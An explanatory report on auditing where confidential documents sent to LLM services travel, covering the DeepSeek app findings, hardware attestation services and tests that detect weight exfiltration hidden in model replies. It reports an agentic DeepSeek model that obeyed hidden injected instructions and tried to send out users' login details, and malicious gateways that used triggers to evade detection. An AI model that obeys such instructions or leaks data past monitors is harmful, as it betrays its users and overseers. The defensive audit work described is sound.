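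Until its host offers this, the contractor can run a statistical audit every month, but it should expect some false alarms. If an honest host has a 5% chance of failing each audit, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. After an alarm, the contractor should repeat the audit with new prompts, once through the gateway and once directly with the host. If only the gateway answers fail, the gateway is the likely cause. If both sets fail, the contractor should ask the host for its exact settings, add them to the calibration and rescore the same answers. If the host won't disclose its settings, or the answers still fail, the contractor should stop using the host.

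## Tracing where prompts and outputs go

The contractor may know which model wrote a summary but not who else received the document. A data-flow audit examines what data a system collects, where the system sends it and who can read it on the way. The contractor can check its own equipment thoroughly, but once a document reaches the gateway or the host, the contractor has to rely mostly on what those companies disclose.

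### Running the audit

1. **List every component that handles data.** Include the app, the software libraries inside it, the gateway, the host, logging services, subcontractors and any tools the model can call. Note what each one needs to receive.
2. **Capture the traffic.** Use a test device with no real documents on it, and record every connection from the first launch onwards. To read encrypted traffic, the auditor installs its own certificate on the device and routes everything through a proxy, which decrypts each message, records it and encrypts it again.
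3. **Inspect the app's code.** Some apps refuse the proxy's certificate, and some encrypt data a second time before sending it. The auditor can attach a tool to the running app that records the data just before encryption.
4. **Plant markers.** Put a unique string in a test document, another in the model's reply and a third in a password or API key that protects nothing. Then search the traffic, logs and crash reports for all three.
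5. **Compare the findings with the contract and the privacy policy.** Look for data that the supplier didn't mention and recipients that it didn't name.
6. **Repeat the audit after every update.**

For the contractor, the first step might produce this list:

| Component | What it needs to receive | Where other data might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Application on staff laptops | The document | Analytics and crash-report libraries |
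| Serving software on the contractor's server | The document | Usage reports, update checks, log forwarding |
| Gateway | The document, or only ciphertext if the contractor encrypts it for the host | The gateway's logs, and any host it chooses |
| Host | The document | Logs, backups, subcontractors |
| Tools the model can call | Nothing, since the model only summarises | Any outgoing connection |

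A marker of 12 random letters and digits will practically never occur by accident. The contractor should use a different marker for each route, so that a match also shows which route the document took. To create a marker that appears only in the reply, the contractor can ask the model to join two halves of a string.

A plain text search can miss a marker that software has compressed or re-encoded. In base64, a common way of encoding data for transmission, the word "kestrel" becomes `a2VzdHJlbA==`, and it can look different if other text comes before it. The auditor has to decompress or decode the captured data before searching it.

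### What DeepSeek's iPhone app sent

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes its model weights and also offers the models through its own app, website and API. In early 2025, its app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. NowSecure (2025), a company that sells app testing, ran the app on real Apple devices and urged organisations to remove it.

When a user first opened the DeepSeek app, it sent unencrypted registration and device data to two addresses at fengkongcloud.com. Anyone able to watch the network could read this data, and an attacker able to intercept the traffic could alter it. Apple's system normally blocks such connections, but DeepSeek had turned off that protection for the whole app.

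The first request contained details such as the device's language and operating system, which reveal little by themselves. Combined with other data, they can identify a person and make an ordinary prompt more revealing. In NowSecure's example, two people ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student, while the other connects through a mobile network for American emergency services, which could make that user a target for espionage.

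NowSecure's summary lists prompts among the data at risk, but the unencrypted requests it published contain device data. All the addresses that handled chats used encrypted connections, so the evidence doesn't show that the app sent prompts unencrypted.

NowSecure listed 28 addresses that the app contacted. Twelve were on DeepSeek's chat domain and ten belonged to Volcengine, a cloud platform run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The rest were the two fengkongcloud.com addresses, three at the customer-messaging service Intercom, and one at Sentry, which collects error reports. The tracking data included the device's name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name.

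Looking up where these servers were could mislead an auditor. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, registered to Level 3 Communications, an American telecommunications company. The lookup doesn't show that a ByteDance service was using the address, and it can't show where the data went next.

NowSecure also inspected the app's code with Frida, a tool that can intercept calls to a chosen function in a running app. It attached Frida to the phone's encryption function and recorded the method, the key, and the data before and after encryption. The app encrypted a user ID with 3DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app itself, so anyone who took the app apart could find the key. This was poor security, but it isn't evidence that the app secretly sent out anything confidential.

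These results describe one version of the app in February 2025. By April, DeepSeek had fixed several of the security flaws that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). NowSecure recommends testing every new version before use. But several addresses on its list have names such as `settings/get`, `log_settings` and `abtest_config`, which suggest that the app downloads some of its settings. If it does, DeepSeek could change what the app records without releasing an update. An auditor should therefore also repeat the capture at regular intervals.

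### What South Korea's authorities reported

On 9 February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service announced the results of what Asia Business Daily's *NIS* calls a technical verification. The service said that DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns, which can help identify people by how they type. It also said that the app could communicate with Chinese companies' servers, such as volceapplog.com, and that chat records could be sent out this way. Kim (2025), in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*, also reports claims that DeepSeek kept data in China indefinitely and shared data with advertisers without letting users opt out.

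South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, reported in preliminary findings on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. Prompts had gone to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the company behind Volcengine. The regulator's head of investigations noted that services such as ChatGPT also transfer data abroad, so the regulator objected to the missing notice and consent, not to the transfer alone.

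DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that it used the service to improve security and the app's design. The regulator answered that this didn't require sending whole prompts. DeepSeek then stopped sending them, probably on 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily gives that date, as does Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*, which attributes it to the regulator's statement. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March.

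DeepSeek gave the regulator documents about overseas transfers, which gave it an advantage over NowSecure. NowSecure saw device data going to Volcengine but didn't report seeing prompts there. Neither Korean newspaper explains whether users' phones sent the prompts directly or DeepSeek's servers passed them on. If the servers passed them on, a recording made on a phone could not have shown the transfer.

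The evidence about keystrokes is weaker. DeepSeek's privacy policy had listed typing patterns and rhythms among the data it collected. The company told the regulator that it had never collected them in any country, and that it had written the clause while still designing the service and had since removed it. This conflicts with the intelligence service's account, unless the app contained the necessary code and DeepSeek never used it. NowSecure doesn't list keystroke collection among its main findings. A recording of the app sending typing data would be better evidence than either side's statement.

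### Observation, policy and inference

The evidence differs for each part of the claim that DeepSeek sends users' data to the Chinese government. Critics often combine these findings into that single claim.

| Claim | Evidence | DeepSeek's position |
|---|---|---|
| The app sent device data without encryption | NowSecure recorded it | Fixed several reported flaws by April 2025 |
| Prompts went to Volcano Engine | The regulator's finding, after an inspection that included DeepSeek's documents | Said it had stopped |
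| The app collected typing patterns | The intelligence service's statement and an earlier privacy policy | Denied it |
| DeepSeek stores users' data in China | DeepSeek's own policy | States it openly |
| The Chinese government reads the data | An inference from where DeepSeek keeps the data and the laws there | Its policy allows some disclosure to public authorities |

DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policies of May 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024) and February 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025) that it stores user data in China. In the version of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data there. It keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, and longer if it has a legal or business reason.

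Comparing versions of a policy can reveal changes that a traffic recording would miss. In the section for European users, the 2025 version of DeepSeek's policy listed prompts, device data, logs and messages to the company as data it could use to improve its services and train its models. The 2026 version adds account data, location data and cookies. According to Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, the policy of 5 December 2024 did not state where data was stored, although the version from seven months earlier named China. Auditors should save a dated copy of each version, since companies usually replace the old one.

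The policy also doesn't cover people who use another company's application built on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek leaves it to that company to explain what happens to its users' data. If the contractor's gateway passed a document to DeepSeek's API, the contractor would need to read the gateway's policy and the API terms, not just DeepSeek's chatbot policy.

The Chinese government could obtain a DeepSeek user's prompts, because DeepSeek keeps the data in China, Chinese national security law can compel companies to disclose data, and DeepSeek's policy allows it to share data with public authorities. None of the findings shows that the government has done so, and China's Foreign Ministry denied making improper demands on companies for data. The possibility may still be reason enough for a government client to ban DeepSeek, because outsiders probably couldn't detect such access.

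### The same weights on the contractor's own machine

According to Kim, the intelligence service's warning was about DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, but the practices it described were those of DeepSeek's online service. Where a document goes depends on how a person uses the model. If they type it into DeepSeek's app, it goes to DeepSeek's servers. If they use DeepSeek's weights through an American host, it goes to that host. If they run the weights on their own machine, it needn't leave that machine. NowSecure advises against the app but suggests using an American host or running the weights locally as alternatives.

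Although weights alone can't open a network connection, the software around them can, for example to check for updates, report errors or forward logs. Custom code in the model's folder can also open one. Christakis cites a finding by the security company HiddenLayer that DeepSeek's official R1 configuration required users to set `trust_remote_code`, which allows such code to run.

A local model can also send data out through its tools. In October 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek models that it ran from downloaded weights. The models worked as agents and read material containing hidden malicious instructions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed those instructions and tried to send out the user's login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the two American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. All three models are now old, but the danger applies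 to any model that can both read untrusted text and use the network.

The contractor can test its own server by disconnecting it from the internet and summarising a few documents. If that works, the server doesn't need outside access to do its job. The contractor can then block all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses, reconnect the server, run documents containing markers and review what the firewall blocked. A blocked attempt to reach an update server is probably harmless, while an attempt to send 60 KB to an unknown address just after someone submitted a 60 KB document needs investigating.

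The laptops need the same test, ideally on a network the contractor controls. A laptop may queue error reports while offline and send them when it reconnects, so the recording should continue for some time afterwards.

### Markers at the gateway

An ordinary gateway decrypts each request to choose a host. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) propose splitting the gateway into two parts. One part handles accounts, quotas and stored records, and receives only ciphertext. The other runs in a TEE, where it decrypts the request, chooses a host and forwards the request. The customer's software checks the TEE's hardware attestation before releasing a document.

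Wang and Tian planted one marker in a prompt, one in the reply and one in the credential that the gateway uses to log in to the host. They searched everything visible to the administrative part of the gateway and found all three markers with an ordinary gateway, but none with the protected design.

This is good evidence that the software didn't accidentally write readable text into a log. It is weaker evidence that the operator couldn't read the data, because a plain-text search won't find a marker in encrypted data, even if the operator has the key. Wang and Tian acknowledge this and base their confidentiality claim on a separate security proof, which assumes that the TEE works as intended and excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

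Their design also lets the customer control which hosts receive a document. The contractor could require the gateway to try host A first and allow host B only if A times out. The protected software checks this rule and the host's address before sending anything. Afterwards it signs a record of every attempt, including failed ones. If the record left out a failed attempt at A and showed only the success at B, the contractor's software would reject it.

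The protection added 0.442 milliseconds to the slowest 5% of requests when the gateway handled one at a time, and reduced the gateway's maximum throughput by about 21%. Those measurements come from a single computer without a TEE, so they exclude the TEE's overhead. Wang and Tian also completed 30 requests to a real AI service through a TEE on Amazon's cloud, which shows the basic path works but barely tests it under load.

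The host still receives the document in readable form. The administrative part also has access to which host the customer used, how many tokens the request took, when it was sent, and a hash of the request. Someone who has a copy of a leaked report and knows the other details of the request could compute the hash and find out whether the contractor had submitted that report.

### Credentials as bait

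Wang and Tian cite a study of malicious gateways as evidence that these risks are real. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways: 28 bought through online shops and marketplaces such as Taobao, and 400 free ones from public communities. They planted their own login credentials for Amazon's cloud to see if anybody used them.

Seventeen of the gateways, or 4%, touched the credentials. One took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. Nine gateways inserted malicious code into replies, so an audit has to cover replies as well as prompts. Two used triggers to avoid detection, so a malicious gateway could pass a short test.

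The sample consisted of cheap and free services, so the 4% doesn't apply to established companies. The figure is also a minimum for these gateways, since an operator can copy a credential without using it.

An honest operator can also expose customers if its gateway is poorly secured. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy gateways, and the traffic through them contained 99 credentials from 440 sessions with OpenAI's Codex. They also counted 401 sessions in which the agent was already running autonomously. An attacker who controlled such a gateway could have altered the replies to those agents, with a good chance of running code on the users' machines.

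A planted credential can show the contractor that a document has been read and acted on, which a marker in captured traffic can't. Suppose the contractor puts a different fake cloud password in each of three test documents and sends one through the gateway, one directly to the host and one to its own server. If somebody later tries the first password, a person or program with access to that document has read it and acted on it, possibly months later and on a machine the contractor has never seen. If nobody tries any of the passwords, the contractor has learned very little. The passwords should give access to nothing of value.

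### What outsiders cannot see

An auditor who watches only the network usually sees the destination, time and size of each message but not its contents. Recording data inside the app captures the contents on the contractor's laptops, but not on the gateway's or host's machines, where the contractor can't install anything.

An outside audit also can't detect copying on the server, because the encrypted connection looks the same whether the host deletes the document after answering, adds it to a training set or forwards it to subcontractors. Christakis recalls that in January 2025 the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines, including chat histories and secret keys. Recording the app's traffic would not have revealed that exposure.

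Deletion is just as hard to confirm, even for a regulator. When DeepSeek resumed downloads in South Korea on 28 April 2025, it added a Korean-language policy that disclosed the four overseas recipients, and it let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. But when Asia Business Daily asked about the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine, an official replied that the regulator couldn't confirm their deletion until it received the relevant materials (*DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Christakis raises the same problem with opt-outs in Europe, where regulators have no obvious way to check that DeepSeek has carried out users' requests.

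Before the contractor sends confidential documents, it should get the host and the gateway to state in the contract how long they keep prompts and replies, which subcontractors receive them and whether anyone may use them for training. Recording more traffic can't replace these terms. The contract should also let an independent auditor inspect the logs and storage systems, since hardware attestation can support only some of these commitments. If either company refuses, the contractor can keep those documents on its own server, where it can block outgoing connections.

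## What attestation can and cannot show about data a model sends out

Hardware attestation can support the claim that the software on the host's machine has no way to send the contractor's documents anywhere except back to the contractor. This is a stronger claim than a traffic recording or a contract can support, because a recording covers only what the system sent while it was being monitored, and a contract states only what the host promised. The claim depends on several conditions, and the chip can attest to only one of them.

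### The case for believing an attested host

Suppose the host says that a document leaves its machine only as part of the reply to the customer who sent it. The contractor could reasonably believe this if four things are true:

1. The chip's signed report shows that the machine loaded software with a particular measurement.
2. Outsiders have built the published source code and got the same measurement.
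3. Reviewers have read that code. They found that it opens no connection except the encrypted one to the customer, writes no documents to disk or to a log, and can't load more code later.
4. The contractor's software checks the report before it sends anything, then encrypts the document with a key that only this machine can use.

If the host later added code to save every document, the measurement would change and the contractor's software would stop sending documents. An audit of network traffic can't give this assurance, because it can't detect a copy the host makes on its own disks.

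The third condition depends on human judgement, because the chip identifies the code but people have to establish that the code doesn't let documents out. They can realistically do this only if there isn't too much code to read. An ordinary server has remote login, debugging tools, log collectors and crash reporters, and documents can leave through any of them.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple built a service along these lines in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives an example of a risk the company wanted to avoid. In an ordinary service, a load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over many servers) may decrypt the traffic and could end up logging thousands of users' requests while staff investigate a fault. The contractor's gateway poses the same risk.

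In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the user's device encrypts each request for particular servers, called nodes, and only for those whose attested measurements match a release in a public transparency log. The load balancers never have the key. The node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. At every restart, it also generates a new random key for its data disk and doesn't save the old one, so nobody can read data left from before the restart.

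Apple's nodes have no remote login or general logging system, which are usual ways for data to leave a server. The only metrics and log entries that can leave a node are those Apple has specified in advance and audited. Nobody can add code to a running node.

PCC falls slightly short of the ideal because Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the programs to learn everything they do. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that the published source includes the attestation and logging code, which is especially useful for checking a claim about outgoing data. Researchers can also boot the software in a virtual environment, and Apple offers rewards for reports of flaws in its privacy claims (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*).

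The design also allows for someone breaking the hardware of a few nodes. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and requests carry a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. The load balancer therefore can't direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised node. If there were 1,000 nodes and each device encrypted its request for ten of them, an attacker with one node could decrypt about 1% of requests, but couldn't choose whose. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls this a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning, and agrees that it limits the damage from hardware leaks.

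The contractor's host probably doesn't offer this protection, because it knows which customer sent each request. A dishonest host could extract one machine's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, then send the contractor's documents to that machine and everyone else's requests to uncompromised ones.

### The services that followed

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, and eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* described it as similar to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes encrypted connections to attested machines, no administrative access to user data, and relays that hide users' addresses. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs.

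| | PCC on Apple's hardware | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | PCC on Google Cloud, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a server's software is acceptable | The user's device, using a public log of Apple's releases | Google's internal systems | The user's device, which accepts only software that Apple approved |
| What outsiders can examine | Every production program and some source code | Hashes of the programs; more for auditors whom Google admits | Every program, once Apple publishes them |
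| Whose hardware it relies on | Apple's | AMD's and Google's | Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's |

Much of the public evidence about Google's service comes from the security firm NCC Group, which Google hired to review it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 person-days of that work. According to the report, the phone encrypts its request to a key that Google stores. Google's systems use that key only for a server that Borg Prime, the company's central control system, has checked. The user therefore has to trust Google that the check took place. Google published hashes of its programs before using them, but only auditors with access to its internal systems could confirm that the servers were running those programs. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

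PCC on Google Cloud addresses a different weakness, which is that on Apple's own hardware one company makes the chips, runs the machines and signs the software. In the new version, any component that could leak user data must have its software attested through at least two independent vendors, and a permanent ledger lists every machine in the service. An attacker with one stolen attestation key would therefore have more to forge. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users had less protection than the full design provides.

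### Connections the software is allowed to make

Besides sending replies, a real service has to report faults, fetch settings and contact other internal services. Its reviewers have to decide whether any of those connections could carry a user's data.

Google describes its policy for outgoing data as "a default of no egress", but there are many exceptions. Anderson and colleagues reviewed more than 370 links to other services from the three main parts of the system, after Google had cut the list to what it considered necessary. They found few obvious privacy problems, but they checked each link only lightly, and some references to the services' definitions did not lead to a definition.

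Google also acknowledged that these restrictions mainly prevent accidents. They aren't designed to stop a malicious program, which could ignore them. A firewall outside the program would be harder to bypass, but the contractor would then need evidence about the firewall too.

Error messages are another permitted channel. Google deliberately crashed each of the three programs while the auditors watched over a screen share, and no program saved a copy of its memory. But the crash tool still displayed the programs' error output, which would include any user data written to it. Google replied that its systems remove everything except fixed text from such messages, but that it could not rule out bugs in that process.

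The contractor should therefore ask its host for a list of every permitted connection and the reason for each. A service that only summarises documents should need very few.

### Tools and replies

An agent sends data out as part of its work. Suppose the contractor let its model look up company names on the web while summarising a confidential merger plan. The model might search for "Acme Bexley merger 14 March", which would reveal the merger to the search company even though the host's software did what the reviewers expected. The measurement covers the code that sends the search, but not the query, which the model writes later, after reading the document.

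Attestation can still help if the measured software limits where the model may connect or asks a person to approve each query. A tool that runs on the attested machine and uses only local data is even safer. Apple lists agentic tool use among the tasks that PCC will run on Google Cloud, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it limits what the tools send.

The reply can also reveal too much if it goes to someone other than the document's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a case in which one person holds a patient's medical notes and another asks whether the symptoms fit stable angina. The second person should get an answer without seeing the notes, but the model may repeat them in its answer even if it runs in a TEE.

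One design trains the model not to quote sensitive text, then has a monitor check each answer and reword any that still reveals sensitive information. In a proof of concept, the reported leakage was negligible, and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Attestation could prove that the monitor was running, but the monitor's accuracy needs separate testing. Even a correct "yes" to a question about a patient tells the person asking something about that patient, and they can ask more questions.

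This doesn't arise when the contractor summarises its own document and reads the summary itself, but it would if the client's staff could query a model that had read all the contractor's files.

### Sizes, times and machines outside the boundary

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length, unless the sender adds padding. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service added none, so an observer on the network could work out the lengths of the request and the reply. If the contractor sends a report of 1,204,336 bytes, somebody who already has a copy could recognise it from its size. Padding every message to the next multiple of 64 KB would make the report the same size as messages of thousands of other original lengths.

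The timing of requests can also reveal information. If a phone summarises each email as it arrives, an observer can tell when the user receives email. The auditors also warned that Google might be able to identify a user who regularly uploads unusually large documents by comparing login times with the times of large requests. They rated the timing problem a medium risk that would be hard to exploit. Google said that traffic from many other users makes such matching difficult, but this protection is weaker when there is less traffic.

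An attestation also covers only the measured machines. In PCC, it doesn't cover the load balancers or the relay, which is acceptable because they can't decrypt requests, although the relay does learn users' network addresses. Google's relays belong to Cloudflare and Fastly, and either company could breach its contract and help Google link a request to a person. The auditors couldn't tell whether some of Google's programs used configuration files that the log didn't track. An untracked setting such as "save requests for debugging" could change what a program records without changing the program's hash.

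The boundary also does not protect against the chips' designer. The processor that runs the model works on unencrypted data, so its designer could add a hidden way to send that data out. In theory, a host could avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but Anderson and colleagues say current methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

### Updates and court orders

An attestation describes the software a machine is running now, which the host may later replace. Devices using PCC check each node before sending it a request, so Apple can't quietly switch to a release that isn't in the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the program, so users may send data to software that no outsider has examined. The log would help researchers discover a harmful release afterwards, but by then the release might have been handling requests for weeks.

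The contractor could be stricter and accept only measurements that its own reviewer has approved. But the host sometimes has to fix a security flaw within hours, and the contractor would then have to accept the fix unread or stop using the service until somebody had read it. The contractor has its own server, so it can wait.

A later release may also use data for a new purpose. Trail of Bits asked in 2024 whether Apple would ever train models in PCC. A release that made such a change would appear in the log, but no one could tell from its measurement what had changed.

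A court order to hand over stored prompts would produce nothing from a machine that doesn't store them. An order to change the software is more dangerous. If a government forced Apple to approve a release that copied requests, devices would accept it as long as it was in the log. The order would at least leave a public trace, and Apple would have to publish the program or break its promise to do so. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's service protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. They think a court order is the most likely reason Google and a relay company would cooperate to identify a user. They also think Google's planned outside checks would probably make even this detectable.

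The contractor therefore needs several kinds of evidence about outgoing data.

| Evidence | What it shows about outgoing data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File signature | Nothing directly; it shows that the weights are the approved ones | Everything that the software around the weights does |
| Provenance attestation | For the serving software, which source code to review | Whether the host runs that software |
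| Hardware attestation | Which software the machine loaded and, if people have reviewed the code, which ways out it has | What passes through the permitted ways out; later bugs; forged reports |
| Traffic capture | Where data went, when and how much, and its contents if the auditor can decrypt it | Other times, and machines that the auditor can't reach |
| Contract | What the host promised, and what the contractor can claim if it breaks the promise | Whether the host keeps the promise |

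### Leaks concealed in ordinary replies

An attacker who controls the serving software could hide information in replies that read normally, then collect it by posing as an ordinary customer. If the attested software keeps nothing between requests, it cannot put one customer's document into another customer's reply. But an attacker who exploits a bug after launch could make the software start keeping data.

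Most research on this problem concerns theft of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called inference verification. The service records every request and reply, together with the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then processes a random sample of the requests again with the same weights and seed. If the original server did not tamper with the replies, nearly every token should match. The check takes less computation than generating the reply did, because the second server can process the finished text in one pass.

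Rounding differences between machines cause a few honest mismatches, so the verifier has to accept more than one token at some positions. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens it would accept at position *t*, the information that a reply can conceal is at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

A position with only one acceptable token can carry no information, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each had exactly two, the limit would be about 0.02 bits per token.

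The paper calculates that, for one model with 30 billion parameters, verification leaves an attacker less than 0.5% of the capacity it would otherwise have. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. On a billion tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10 million false alarms and the second 100,000.

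The bound also rests on strong assumptions. The attacker can't tamper with the records or the verifier, can't predict which replies the verifier will check, and can't use the timing of messages to leak data. Verification alone doesn't block a leak, although a service could hold each reply until it passes. Verification also wouldn't catch a backdoor in the weights, because the trusted server would run the same weights and reproduce the same output.

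### A test that watches many replies

A patient attacker could leak so little data in each reply that no single reply looks suspicious. Adding up the evidence over many replies helps, but a service that keeps testing honest replies will eventually raise a false alarm unless the test accounts for repeated checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents such a test.

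The test keeps a score that starts at 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by

$$E = 1+\lambda(A-q)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. The value *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, the highest value the test would then allow. A reply with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other reply halves it. If one honest reply in ten contains one, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Four replies in a row with such mismatches would raise the score from 1 to about 915.

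The researchers average seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raise an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the test runs, provided the requests and the serving system stay like those used to set *q*.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test detected every simulated leak on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 replies. These leaks carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knew the seed could leak more slowly and was much harder to detect. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm within 250 replies.

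| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models had three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the first two, which made the leaks harder to detect. No honest series of replies triggered an alarm. By comparison, a rule that used Rinberg and colleagues' token scores and raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token flagged nearly every honest series. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed that rule; they left each service to decide how to combine the scores. The new results are also limited because the researchers drew all 1,000 simulated series for each setting from the same 250 replies.

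A slow leak is more serious when the secret is small. At 0.02 bits per token, a service that produces a billion tokens a day would leak 20 million bits, or 2.5 MB, a day. Leaking a 1 TB model at that rate would take 400,000 days, or more than a thousand years. Rinberg and colleagues' figure of 200 days is much shorter mainly because the service in their example sends out roughly 250 times as much text. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 12,800 tokens, or 32 replies of 400 tokens each.

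The test missed leaks large enough to carry such keys. The 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B totaled about 70,000 tokens, so the fastest of these leaks could have carried around 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their test may slow the theft of a whole model but doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

The contractor couldn't use this test to detect a leak of its own documents, since the leak would be in replies to other customers. It can ask whether the host checks all its traffic this way, and whether the host keeps its keys away from the software that handles requests. Apple separates the two in PCC on Google Cloud, where a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys. The contractor can also remove passwords from documents before sending them. But it often can't remove the name that makes a document confidential, and a 20-character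 name, at eight bits per character, would fit into 8,000 tokens.

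## How government restrictions on a provider change the work

A contractor can decide for itself how much evidence it needs before trusting a supplier, but once a government bars that supplier, the contractor has to show that none of the supplier's products are in its work. In 2026, the United States used the same law to bar DeepSeek because of its ties to China and to bar Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, after a dispute over how the military could use them.

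Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) to a 2017 directive against Kaspersky, a maker of antivirus software. Under the act, a council of agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. Three officials then decide separately, one each for civilian, defence and intelligence systems. A barred supplier has 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The first order, in September 2025, applied only to the intelligence agencies.

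### Three orders against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order against DeepSeek, number 2026-01, on 24 July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June. The order took effect immediately, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't publish it until 20 October.

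Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and keep those companies' products off approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Only the removal requirement mentions third-party products, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy another company's DeepSeek-based tool and then have to remove it at once. A contractor therefore shouldn't treat a product's approved listing as evidence that it contains nothing from DeepSeek.

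The civilian order doesn't cover national security systems or systems that hold the most restricted intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that both appear in full in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, and that neither gives reasons. The civilian order is broader because it includes third-party products. A contractor with both civilian and military clients would find it simplest to apply the civilian order to all its work.

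DHS gave several reasons for the order:

- DeepSeek keeps user data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' systems.
- Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user's device.
- Prompts from federal employees or vendors could carry sensitive data to China and help produce "actionable intelligence".
- Outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.
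- The models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws.
- The models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, a reason reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

CyberScoop notes that the privacy concerns about DeepSeek could also apply to other Chinese and American models, and that the order names no other Chinese developer. A contractor could therefore replace DeepSeek's API with another Chinese company's and comply with the order while still sending its documents to China.

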